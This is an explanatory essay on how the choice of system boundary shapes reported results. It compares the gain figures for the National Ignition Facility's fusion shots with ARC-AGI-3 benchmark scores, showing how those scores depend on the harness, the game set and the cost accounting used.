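# Where to draw the system boundary when reporting AI capability and safety results

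## What fusion breakeven disputes show about system boundaries

In reports on artificial intelligence (AI), the system boundary separates what a result counts from what it leaves out. A developer who publishes a test score has already decided, often without writing it down, which software was being tested, whose labour the score reflects and which costs to include. Safety results depend on the same choice. Including a filter that blocks dangerous requests in the system may greatly change the rate of harmful answers. Two teams can therefore run the same experiment, measure everything correctly and still publish different numbers.

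Engineers and physicists have long used system boundaries, because they must define the region an energy account covers before they can draw it up. Nuclear fusion is an unusually clear example. Since the 1950s, fusion researchers have tried to reach breakeven, where a controlled reaction releases more energy than they put in, but they have repeatedly disagreed over which energy counts as "put in". For one laser shot in December 2022, the gain (energy out divided by energy in) ranges from about 170 to about 0.01, depending on which input energy is counted.

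Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. In the usual fuel, a mix of the hydrogen isotopes deuterium and tritium, the products weigh slightly less than the original nuclei, and the reaction releases the difference as energy. Some machines hold the hot fuel in magnetic fields, while others crush a tiny amount of fuel so fast that it burns before it can fly apart, an approach called inertial confinement. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is the largest laser machine that uses inertial confinement. Its 192 beams enter a metal cylinder about a centimetre tall, called a hohlraum, and heat the inner wall until it gives off x-rays. The x-rays blast away the surface of a two-millimetre diamond capsule, which drives the rest of the capsule inward and crushes the fuel inside until it fuses.

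### Gain across a closed line

Fusion gain is energy out divided by energy in. Calculating it requires drawing a boundary around part of the apparatus and counting the energy that crosses it. The output is usually all the energy the fusion reactions release, wherever the boundary is drawn. The heating energy also leaves as heat, but the usual definition subtracts it. The input depends on the boundary. At NIF, electricity becomes laser light, the light becomes x-rays, the capsule absorbs some of the x-rays, and the imploding capsule compresses the fuel. Because energy is lost at every stage, a boundary drawn close around the fuel gives a much smaller input, and so a higher gain, than one drawn at the power socket.

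*Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) gives formulas for most of these lines. The formulas are ratios of power, but for a single pulse, ratios of energy give the same result. The only exception in the list below is capsule gain, which comes from the NIF experimenters.

- Fuel gain = fusion energy ÷ energy absorbed by the fuel.
- Capsule gain = fusion energy ÷ x-ray energy absorbed by the capsule.
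- Scientific gain = fusion energy ÷ heating energy delivered to the fuel or target. In laser fusion the usual name is target gain, and the "target" includes the hohlraum as well as the capsule. Scientific breakeven is a value of 1.
- Wall-plug gain = fusion energy ÷ electricity drawn to produce it.
- Engineering gain = (electricity produced − electricity drawn) ÷ electricity drawn. Engineering breakeven is a value of 0, since at that point the plant makes exactly as much electricity as it uses.

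Efficiencies connect one line to the next. Let the driver be the equipment that heats the fuel (at NIF, the laser), and let its efficiency be the share of the electricity that arrives at the target as heating energy. Then:

- scientific gain = share of heating energy the fuel absorbs × fuel gain
- wall-plug gain = driver efficiency × scientific gain
- engineering gain = driver efficiency × heat-to-electricity efficiency × (scientific gain + 1) − 1

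The "+ 1" in the bracket represents the heating energy, which ends up as heat in the walls and can drive a turbine along with the fusion energy.

The choice of boundary matters more when more energy is lost between one boundary and the next. In magnetic fusion machines, the fuel absorbs about 90% of the heating energy, according to typical values listed by Wurzel and Hsu, so researchers can use Q for both fuel gain and scientific gain with little error. In the kind of laser fusion done at NIF, the fuel absorbs only about 0.9%, so treating the two gains as the same would produce an error of about a factor of a hundred.

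Wall-plug gain divides heat output by electricity input. A machine with a wall-plug gain of 1 would release as much fusion energy as it drew from the grid, but it would still fall well short of powering itself, because a steam turbine turns only about 40% of heat into electricity. Wurzel and Hsu still regard reaching a gain of 1 as fusion's "Kitty Hawk moment", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew, and they say that scientific breakeven does not deserve the name.

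Scientific breakeven isn't strictly necessary for net electricity either. Wurzel and Hsu describe a case where 90% of the electricity reaches the fuel as heating and the plant recovers 95% of all outgoing energy as electricity. With a scientific gain of only 0.5, the formula gives 0.9 × 0.95 × 1.5 − 1, or roughly 0.3, so the plant has electricity to spare. No steam plant comes near those efficiencies, but the case does show that "more out than in" can be true at the target or at the grid without being true at both.

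### Three shots at the National Ignition Facility

On 8 August 2021, a NIF shot produced more fusion energy than its capsule absorbed, but less than the laser delivered to the target. *Lawson Criterion for Ignition Exceeded in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb, Acree and Adams, 2022) reports 1.37 megajoules (MJ) of fusion energy from 1.917 MJ of laser light, with a capsule gain of 5.8 and a target gain of 0.72. The reported gains imply that the capsule absorbed about 0.24 MJ and the fuel about 0.018 MJ, or roughly 1% of the laser energy.

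Livermore announced the shot using the inner system boundaries. According to Physics Today's *Lawrence Livermore claims a milestone in laser fusion*, the laboratory claimed that the reaction had yielded more energy than the fuel absorbed to start it, and the supporting figures were 1.3 MJ released and 250 kJ absorbed by the capsule. The claim is correct, but it shifts slightly between boundaries, because it is about the fuel and the 250 kJ figure is for the capsule around it. The fuel absorbed less than a tenth of that energy.

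The August shot met some definitions of ignition but not others. In physics, ignition is the point at which the fuel heats itself faster than it loses heat, so its temperature keeps rising. The engineer John Lawson worked out the conditions for useful fusion in 1955, and later researchers adapted his criterion into many versions for inertial fusion. Abu-Shawareb and colleagues found that the shot met nine of them. It did not meet the definition that a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences adopted in 1997, which requires more fusion energy than laser energy and is therefore the same test as scientific breakeven. Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, likewise record the shot as achieving ignition in the hot centre of the fuel but not in the Academy's sense.

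On 5 December 2022, with a slightly thicker capsule and about 8% more laser energy, NIF produced 3.15 MJ of fusion energy from 2.05 MJ of laser light, a target gain of 1.54. This was the first controlled fusion experiment of any type to pass scientific breakeven. The peer-reviewed paper, *Achievement of Target Gain Larger than Unity in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb, 2024), rounds the fusion yield to 3.1 ± 0.16 MJ and the target gain to 1.5, and reports a capsule gain of 12.

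The lasers, meanwhile, drew several hundred megajoules from the grid. Kritcher (2023), the shot's lead designer, put the wall-plug energy at upwards of 300 to 400 MJ in a seminar talk. The figure in Breakthrough Institute's *Fusion Breakeven Is a Science Breakthrough* is roughly 300 MJ, and Cartlidge, in *National Ignition Facility’s ignition milestone sparks fresh push for laser fusion*, gives around 400. Dividing 3.15 MJ by these inputs yields a wall-plug gain between 0.008 and 0.0105, or about 0.01. (The Breakthrough Institute labels its 0.0105 "engineering gain" while noting that it leaves out the conversion to electricity. In Wurzel and Hsu's vocabulary it is the wall-plug gain. The engineering gain, if NIF had a turbine, would be about −0.99.)

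| Line drawn at | August 2021 | December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| The fuel | 75.6 | 172.8 |
| The capsule | 5.8 | 12 |
| The target | 0.72 | 1.5 |
| The power socket | about 0.004 | about 0.01 |

The bottom entry for 2021 assumes that the lasers drew the same 300 to 400 MJ as in 2022. Every row of the table shows real progress over time. The four entries in each column describe the same event, measured with different system boundaries.

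Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports that NIF has since reached a target gain of 4.13, the current record, by obtaining 8.6 MJ from 2.08 MJ of laser light on 7 April 2025. If the electricity draw was similar, the wall-plug gain was between 0.02 and 0.03.

Reporting a record also involves choosing which attempts to count. *National Ignition Facility's laser-fusion milestone ignites debate* (Cartlidge, 2022) reports that when Livermore's scientists tried to repeat their August 2021 result, they got between less than a fifth and about half of the energy. They mainly suspected tiny voids and pits in the diamond capsules. Two repeats of the December 2022 shot reached target gains of 1.9 and 1. By May 2025 eight shots had passed 1, so scientific breakeven no longer rests on a single unusually good capsule, but the record gain of 4.13 is still not typical.

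### What a power plant would need

The distance from a target gain to a working plant follows from a short calculation. Suppose the plant draws one unit of electricity for its laser. If the driver efficiency is *e*, the target receives *e* units of light. If the target gain is *G*, the fuel releases *G* × *e* units of fusion energy. If the plant converts heat to electricity with efficiency *c*, it generates *c* × *G* × *e* units. Engineering breakeven requires this to equal the one unit drawn, and so:

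*G* = 1 ÷ (*e* × *c*)

NIF's laser is about 0.5% efficient. With 40% conversion of heat to electricity, the target gain needed for engineering breakeven is 1 ÷ (0.005 × 0.4), or 500. For a 20% efficient laser, it is 1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.4), or 12.5. Wurzel and Hsu's fuller formula gives 499 and 11.5 because it also puts the laser's own heat through the turbine. Even in a calculation this detailed, someone has to decide whether to include that heat within the system boundary.

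The record gain of 4.13 thus falls short of the required gain by a factor of about 120 with NIF's laser and about 3 with the more efficient one. The more efficient laser does not exist at the required size. Longview Fusion Energy Systems, which former Livermore scientists founded to build such a plant, counts on a laser efficiency of 18% but concedes that nobody has yet packaged the necessary diodes into a beamline for a fusion-scale laser.

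Riccardo Betti, a laser fusion researcher at the University of Rochester, puts the requirement higher. He told Cartlidge that modern diode-pumped lasers could reach 20% efficiency, but that even they would need target gains of "at least 50–100" because a power plant needs a margin that covers, among other things, the losses in turning heat into electricity. The calculation supports his estimate. At a gain of 12.5, the laser uses all the electricity the plant generates, leaving none to sell. At 50, the plant generates four units for every unit the laser draws and can sell three; at 100, it generates eight and can sell seven. Wurzel and Hsu's rule of thumb gives a similar range. They say scientific gain times driver efficiency should be at least 10, which requires a gain of at least 50 for a 20% laser and 100 for a 10% one. The Breakthrough Institute gives a wider range of 20 to 80, leaving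 economics aside.

Livermore wants to raise NIF's maximum laser energy to 2.6 MJ, which it estimates would make yields above 30 MJ possible. A 30 MJ yield would be a target gain of about 11.5, almost exactly what a 20% efficient laser would need for engineering breakeven. NIF itself would remain far below engineering breakeven, because its laser would still waste more than 99% of the electricity it uses.

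These ratios measure only energy. Betti also points out that a plant would have to fire several times a second, whereas NIF fires about once a day, and that each target could cost at most a few tens of cents. NIF's targets cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each. A plant could have an excellent engineering gain and still go bankrupt, so even the widest energy boundary leaves out factors that matter to a buyer of electricity.

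### The quarrel over "net energy"

The US Department of Energy presented the December 2022 shot at a press conference in Washington on 13 December, and the phrase "net energy gain" was repeated around the world. Steven Krivit, a science writer who has followed nuclear energy claims since 2000, thought the phrase was deceptive. According to WHYY's *Why the nuclear fusion ‘net energy gain’ is more hype than breakthrough* (2022), he alleged no error in the experiment and accepted that the phrase is technically correct about the reaction. He objected to its use, without explanation, alongside talk of limitless energy and commercial plants within decades, when the press release and the events around it never mentioned the electricity. "They completely omitted the power to operate [the entire device]," he said. The machine used about a hundred times more energy than it made, but an ordinary listener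 who hears "net energy gain" will suppose that it made more than it used.

Krivit had seen the same thing before at ITER, the international magnetic fusion project under construction in France. Its promoters promised ten times more energy out than in. That was true of the reaction inside the vessel, but an ITER scientist later admitted that the output of the whole operation would roughly equal its input. Michel Claessens, a former ITER communications director, told WHYY that people simply accepted the tenfold figure and that it was a good selling argument. ITER eventually softened its claims.

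Defenders of the NIF result can fairly say that target gain was an established measure decades before 2022, so Livermore did not invent it to make its result look better. *Scientific Breakeven for Fusion Energy*, a short note whose latest data date from October 2013, traces the measure through forty years of publications. John Nuckolls and his co-authors divided fusion energy by laser energy in the 1972 paper that first described laser fusion. A 1974 review placed breakeven where the two are equal, and NIF's project head used the same meaning in 2007. The note also puts the gain that a typical inertial fusion power plant needs at 70, so the researchers who called a gain of 1 "scientific breakeven" almost certainly knew it was not enough for a working plant.

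That note, however, is itself a complaint about a boundary. In 2013 some reports credited NIF with "scientific break-even" because a shot had released more energy than the imploding fuel had received. This moved the boundary inward from the target to the fuel but kept the same term. Under the established definition, NIF's best gain at the time was 0.0078, less than a hundredth of the gain of 1 that break-even requires. The long-published definition therefore supports Livermore's claim in 2022 and counts against the 2013 claim, which is some evidence that it wasn't chosen to favor the lab.

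There is also a physics argument for leaving out the laser's efficiency, since it is a separate problem from the target's behaviour and different people work on it. Wurzel and Hsu prefer scientific gain for judging the remaining physics risk of a fusion concept, because it counts every loss between the vacuum vessel and the fuel but none from the power supply. Abu-Shawareb explains that NIF's designers chose a laser that gave them the best chance of ignition and did not optimise it for net energy. The facility's main job is to supply data for maintaining the US nuclear weapons stockpile without test explosions, so its electricity use is a poor measure of its success.

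The scientists said openly in both the 2022 and the 2024 papers that a target gain above 1 does not imply net energy in any practical sense, and in the later one they added that the facility typically consumes 100 times the laser energy. Omar Hurricane, chief scientist of Livermore's fusion programme, had told Cartlidge before the December shot that a gain of 1 would not mean net energy. He called breakeven "the next public relations event" because he thought the physical definition of ignition mattered more.

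Krivit seems right about the phrase, but he seems wrong that the result is, practically speaking, irrelevant. Wall-plug gain is driver efficiency times target gain, and no laser plant can work unless target gain is large. Between October 2013 and April 2025, NIF raised target gain from 0.0078 to 4.13, more than five hundredfold. An engineer who wants to build a plant has reason to care about that increase, however inefficient NIF's own laser is, but can't read the 4.13 as a gain in electricity.

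The dispute is heated in large part because people confuse two different faults. The first is a wrong number. A small example is the laser energy of the August 2021 shot, which is 1.917 MJ in the original paper, 1.97 MJ in Cartlidge and 1.89 MJ in the 2024 paper. Abu-Shawareb explains that the last revision was made because neutrons had disturbed the instruments that measure the laser, so the reported energies had to be lowered by a few percent. Better measurement can fix this kind of fault, and in this case the correction barely changed the target gain.

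The other fault is attaching a correct number to the wrong claim. The same article by Cartlidge opens by saying that the 2021 shot gave off over 70% of the energy "used to power the laser". The 70% is actually the share of the energy that the laser delivered. Powering the laser took more than a hundred times as much, as Hurricane's remark later in the article makes clear. Better instruments or a repeat of the experiment would not fix this, because the measurement was correct. The remedy is to change the claim to fit the system boundary, or to move the boundary and compute a new number. "Net energy gain" for the December 2022 shot has the same fault. Kim Budil, Livermore's director, avoided it at a public meeting in June 2026 by naming the input. She described the breakthrough as more fusion energy out of an experiment than the laser energy required to drive it (Council on Foreign Relations,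 *Science Fair Series*, 2026).

Critics can easily make the same mistake, as the electricity figure shows. Cartlidge says the laser needs 400 MJ, while WHYY says the entire device took 400 MJ to operate. The facility is the size of a football stadium and also has pumps, cooling and lights. Whether the 400 MJ includes them doesn't affect the argument about a hundredfold shortfall, but it would matter a good deal in comparing two machines close to breakeven.

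### The layers of an AI result

AI results also have nested system boundaries. The innermost usually contains only the model, meaning the trained network, run at a stated reasoning setting (a limit on how much it computes before it answers) and without added software. The next boundary adds the harness, which many sources call a "scaffold". The harness is the software that builds the model's context (the text it works from), gives it tools such as a web browser, keeps its memory, retries after failures and determines when to stop. Safeguards are the filters, monitors and blocks that a developer places around a model to prevent harmful use. The model, harness, tools and safeguards together make up the system. A deployment is a system in use, including its users and operators, the permissions they have granted it and the surroundings it acts on.

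All of these depend on people who chose the tasks, wrote the instructions, threw out failed runs and checked the answers. Somebody also paid for the computation, a large amount to train the model and a smaller amount each time it answers. Like NIF's electricity, these inputs are easy to leave out of a headline without making it false.

The most common AI result is a benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading them, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks solved or the average points earned. The score applies to one particular setup, which includes the model, its settings, the harness, and the number of attempts and amount of time and money allowed per task. People nearly always quote the score under the model's name alone, although the same model can score very differently on the same benchmark in different harnesses.

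The distinction between a wrong number and a wrong claim also applies to AI results, with little adjustment. Suppose a laboratory switches off a model's safeguards, asks it for dangerous instructions and reports how often it complies. The percentage may be accurate for the model, but it doesn't describe the product that the public uses, which runs with filters. Likewise, a low percentage from the filtered product doesn't show that the model itself is harmless.

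System boundaries are harder to handle in AI than in fusion for two reasons. First, fusion researchers measure every input in joules, so they can convert a result from one boundary to another by multiplying by an efficiency. Computation, money and hours of skilled labour have no common unit, and a harness that adds ten percentage points to one model's score may not add ten to another's. Second, fusion gain is output energy divided by input energy, so a reader who sees a gain of 1.54 can at least ask which input was counted. A benchmark score is the number of tasks solved divided by the number attempted, which leaves out the resources used to solve them. The reader has to find those in the accompanying text, if the developer reported them.

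## Decide what question the score must answer: the ARC-AGI-3 results

Anyone reporting an AI result should write down the claim before drawing the system boundary, because the claim determines what the system should include. A physicist asking whether fusion fuel burned well can leave out the electricity used by the laser, but an engineer asking whether a plant could power itself has to count it. Similarly, a score from a nearly bare model may be the right evidence for one claim about AI and useless for another.

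### Four claims and the setup each needs

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) advises outside organisations that test advanced models. It separates three kinds of claim and recommends a setup for each.

The claim may be that a system can do a certain type of task with good elicitation, meaning that someone works hard to get the best out of it. Testing this claim requires the strongest credible setup, with the harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably choose. With a weak harness, a failed task may only show that the evaluator left out something any serious user would have added. If scores are still rising when the budget runs out, OpenAI advises the evaluator to publish the result as a lower bound.

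A controlled comparison tests whether one system outperforms another under the same conditions. The evaluator fixes the tasks, the scoring and the budget, and runs every system in one shared harness or in a small set of harnesses chosen beforehand. Some systems will score below their best, and the evaluator accepts that in order to give them all the same setup. An evaluator who gives each system its own optimised harness can still publish the scores together, but should label them as a comparison of whole systems.

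To test a claim that safeguards will hold, the evaluator leaves them on and mounts the strongest credible attack for a stated kind of attacker and budget, including any harness the attacker would build. A test that uses only simple prompts can show only how well the safeguards hold against simple prompts.

A fourth claim, which the playbook doesn't list separately, is about what a customer will get. To test it, an evaluator should run the product as sold, with its own harness and safeguards, the reasoning settings and usage limits of the customer's plan, and the sort of instructions customers write. OpenAI comes close to this when it asks evaluators to run its models at least once in Codex, its coding agent, because users are likely to rely on that interface. But it asks for the Codex run as a minimum for capability tests, which have a different purpose. In a capability test, a refusal hides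 what the model can do, whereas for a customer it means the product didn't do the task.

### The games and the efficiency score

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the nonprofit in 2024 to track how far AI is from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The rules are in the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

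In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told the goal or what the keys do, and has to work out the rules by trying things. The game waits for each move, so reflexes don't matter. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes one of the public games, FT09. Small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. Each click changes a tile to its next colour, and later levels add controls that change several tiles together.

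ARC Prize made 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private games for its competition. The second set is only semi-private because ARC Prize has to send those games to the companies' servers, and some may leak. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

The score depends on how many moves the AI needs compared with people:

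- level score = (human baseline moves ÷ AI's moves)², or 0 for an unfinished level
- game score = average of the level scores, each weighted by its level number
- benchmark score = average of the game scores

If the human baseline for a level is 10 moves, an AI that takes 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 would get 1%. Beating the baseline earns a little extra credit, but no game score can exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an AI can't make up for failing the hard levels by doing very well on the easy ones. To save money, ARC Prize stops an AI that has used five times the baseline number of moves on a level, which makes 4% the lowest possible score for completing one.

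A score of 100% is well above what an ordinary person would get. The baseline for each level comes from a middling player among those who finished it, and many testers didn't finish. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

Unlike most benchmark scores, the ARC-AGI-3 score divides by an input, but that input is only the number of moves in the game. ARC Prize doesn't count reasoning, tool calls or retries inside the model as moves, so a system that spends a thousand dollars thinking about each move can earn the same score as one that spends a cent. Its leaderboard therefore also plots the cost of each run.

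### Starting with no harness

ARC Prize decided not to use a harness on its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure how a general system copes with a new task. It compared the AI to a person who walks into the testing centre without preparation. A harness can carry its author's knowledge of the games into the score. As an extreme example, ARC Prize released a "harness" that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human solutions. Without a harness, the best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

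The policy also rested on an experiment in which ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses using three of the public games, then ran the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. One harness, from a team at Duke University, let the model write code to search its own record of the game. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. On BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper takes this as clear evidence that harness gains on familiar games don't carry over to unfamiliar ones.

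The two results don't quite show that. TR87 is not one of the three games the paper names as the basis for the harnesses, so by the paper's account it should have been as unfamiliar as BP35, yet the gain carried over to it almost completely. The experiment does show that one harness can raise a model's score by 97 points on one game and not at all on another, which is reason enough not to treat a harness score from a few games as a measure of general ability.

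Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment is better evidence for ARC Prize's worry. They had AI models write their own harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, play five development games, and revise the code twice based on the results. They also scored the harnesses on twenty other games that were not used in the revisions. Across 27 attempts, the two revisions raised the average score by 8.42 points on the development games and by 2.80 points on the others (95% interval: −1.44 to 7.35). So about two-thirds of the apparent improvement failed to transfer, and the rest may have been chance.

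"No harness" was never literally true, either. Some software had to send the model each new grid, decide how much of the earlier game to include and tell the model what to do. ARC Prize later called this software the Standard harness, and it has changed at least once. ARC Prize announced a new standing instruction in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, a post about a later Claude model. The instruction explicitly invited models to carry notes from one move to the next. ARC Prize didn't retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost an estimated $40,000. OpenAI's playbook commends METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, for rerunning its models when it changed its testing software. ARC Prize's decision is understandable at that price, but comparing scores from before and after the change is not strictly a controlled comparison.

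### What OpenAI changed in July 2026

In May, ARC Prize studied 160 replays and reasoning traces from two leading models. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7 on the semi-private games. When OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%, OpenAI examined some of the attempts itself. It was puzzled that a model that had solved long-open mathematical problems and finished a Pokémon game did so badly at simple puzzles.

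OpenAI traced much of the trouble to what the model could remember. Its models write private reasoning before each reply or action. The official harness discarded that reasoning after every move, so Sol still had the record of its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and deductions behind them, and had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also cut the oldest messages, and Sol began to lose the record of its moves.

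OpenAI rebuilt the harness with two settings of its Responses API, which outside developers use to call its models. One setting keeps the private reasoning from earlier moves in the conversation. The other, compaction, replaces old material with a summary when the conversation gets too long. OpenAI says it trained its models to work with both settings and uses both in ChatGPT and Codex. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. With access to its earlier reasoning, it spent less time on each move and followed more coherent strategies.

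An experiment on much simpler tasks helps explain why forgetting hurts performance so much. In *When the Harness Decides Success*, Lencevicius (2026) gave a small OpenAI model a fact early in an episode and asked for it later, after a harness had cut the early turns. When the model could look the fact up again, it answered correctly in all 200 episodes. When it couldn't, it was right in 15 of 200, about what guessing among ten options would give. That failure is expected because the harness had removed the answer, but cutting old context did not reduce success as long as the model could recover what it had lost.

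In ARC-AGI-3, the valuable facts are mostly rules that the player has inferred and that no screen displays. A model that has lost a rule can rediscover it by experimenting, but that takes moves, and the score penalises moves by the square.

### Checking the games before comparing the scores

The two settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, a factor of 2.9. The 7.8% score comes from the semi-private games, so using it as the baseline would exaggerate the gain to a factor of 4.9, which also reflects the change of games.

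The comparison with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has the same flaw. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that Opus 5 had scored a few days earlier. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists the 30.2% as verified, and ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* states that verified scores for commercial models come from the semi-private games. The two scores therefore come from different games as well as different harnesses.

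| Score | Model | Games | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol | semi-private | official |
| 13.3% | GPT-5.6 Sol | public | official |
| 38.3% | GPT-5.6 Sol | public | OpenAI's, with both settings on |
| 30.2% | Claude Opus 5 | semi-private | official |
| 100% | either model | public | harnesses that people developed for the benchmark |

The last row comes from Lehmann and Vahdati's summary of other teams' work. Sol therefore has three scores on the same 25 games, all with the same trained network.

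Nobody can convert the 38.3% into a semi-private score with confidence. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones, while ARC Prize's current policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. Sol's results under the official harness fit the paper's description. If the two settings had multiplied Sol's semi-private score by the same 2.9, it would have reached about 22%, below Opus 5. This is only a rough guess, but it shows that the headline didn't follow from the numbers.

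But a fair comparison might have favoured Opus 5 less than the official one did. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested Sol through an older kind of API that lacked features Anthropic's API already offered. If it did, Sol was at a disadvantage even though the harness looked the same for both companies.

### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

By September, ARC Prize had settled on two official setups. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and leaves it to keep its own notes. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features each company designed for its own models, which for OpenAI are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both setups at six levels of reasoning effort, all on the semi-private games.

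| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Gap in points | Standard cost, rounded | Adapter cost, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
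| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The usual headline scores, 62.7% on Standard (for $26,098) and 99.9% on Adapter (for $18,817), are each the best of six runs on that harness, and the two runs used different effort settings. With both harnesses at max effort, the gap is 35.9 points. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so the order of the Adapter scores probably means little, but the gap between the harnesses is far too large to be chance. Every Adapter run also cost less than every Standard run.

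More reasoning raised scores a great deal on the Standard harness but hardly at all on the Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with reasoning set to "none" on the Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort on the Standard harness by 34 points. If "none" means what it appears to mean, that run had little private reasoning to carry over, so the summaries or some other part of the Adapter must have produced most of the gain.

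Lencevicius tried to find out which part matters, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games. He changed the Standard harness into the Adapter one step at a time:

| Setup | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard harness | 9.2 |
| Summaries in place of cut messages | 63.1 |
| Summaries, without the instruction to keep notes | 36.3 |
| Provider Adapter (summaries and retained reasoning, no notes instruction) | 71.8 |

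Replacing the cuts with summaries closed 86% of the gap without any retained reasoning. This matters for fairness between companies because any harness can prompt any model for a summary. ARC Prize could probably remove much of the disadvantage by adding summaries to its shared harness, without using any proprietary features.

However, the experiment is small. Lencevicius chose games with a known large gap and counted one run for each game and setup. Two runs of one game on the Standard harness scored 18 and 58. The share due to retained reasoning is especially uncertain, because it is 57% with the run he counted and 35% with the run it replaced.

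The cost of ARC Prize's runs also raises boundary questions. Its policy caps any single semi-private run at $10,000, and the *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* claims to show only systems that cost less than that. All twelve Astra runs cost more, up to five times as much, and the post with the results gives no reason for the exception. If ARC Prize waived the cap for one model and enforced it for others, that would affect a comparison between them.

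The best run, by Astra, cost about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. It suggests that the electricity a brain uses, about 0.067 cents a game, is a closer equivalent to the AI's cost. On that basis Astra would be about half a million times as expensive as a person. But ARC Prize prices AI runs at retail rates, which have to cover chips, buildings and staff as well as electricity. The comparison therefore sets the system boundary around just the brain for the person, but around a whole company for the AI. The testers' fee is the better match, and it makes Astra about 27 times as expensive as a person, excluding the $5 bonuses.

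### How the 99.9% travelled

The opening paragraph of OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" but doesn't name the harness. News reports then compared that score with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that it did so too, and gives the proper comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still an eightfold improvement in two months.

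TNW's headline overcorrects, because Sol was already using retained reasoning and compaction in July and scored 38.3% on the public games, so those features alone don't produce 99.9%. Astra also improved greatly on the harness that lacks them. The model and the harness both contributed to the 99.9%, but nobody can divide it into a share for each because the effect of one depends on the other.

ARC Prize considers Astra to have passed human efficiency on these games because, at max effort on the Adapter, the model used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It acknowledges that this claim concerns moves in games with fixed rules and definite goals, and it declined to call the result AGI.

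In November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that its 100% score required the Provider Adapter. A reader could easily miss that, because ARC Prize's *Results* gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and doesn't name the harness. It lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released the same month, at 97.72%, but doesn't show whether their setups were comparable. It also still lists Sol at 7.78% and Opus 5 at 30.16%, their July scores on the official harness. Anyone who uses these scores to measure progress since July will count the effect of changing the harness as progress in the models.

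### Testing Chollet's rule

Chollet answered OpenAI's July post with a rule. According to The Decoder, he excludes any harness that was made to solve the benchmark or that contains knowledge of its format. He accepts general API settings that weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every API user can switch on. He conceded that differences between companies' settings create "a potential parity issue", which he could accept if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

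The rule handles the clear cases well. It excludes the harness that replays human solutions and allows retained reasoning and compaction, which OpenAI built for long conversations in general. It also suits the comparison with people better than the March policy did, because the human testers could remember their earlier moves.

Chollet's rule is less clear about general products such as Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. Nobody built them for puzzle games, and any customer can use them, but they let a model write and run programs. ARC Prize switches such tools off by default. It did test Astra in a harness that could run code, and the model wrote maze solvers and programs to predict how patrolling guards would move. ARC Prize treats that as the performance of the model and its tools together, because the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. Withholding tools is reasonable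 when comparing AI with people, but the rule Chollet stated doesn't require it.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper objects to task-built harnesses because the score would then partly measure the intelligence of the people who designed them. That objection doesn't apply when the model under test writes its own harness, but the rule would still exclude the harness as made for the benchmark. In Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment, models wrote such harnesses, no person edited the code, and some of the harnesses reached nearly perfect scores.

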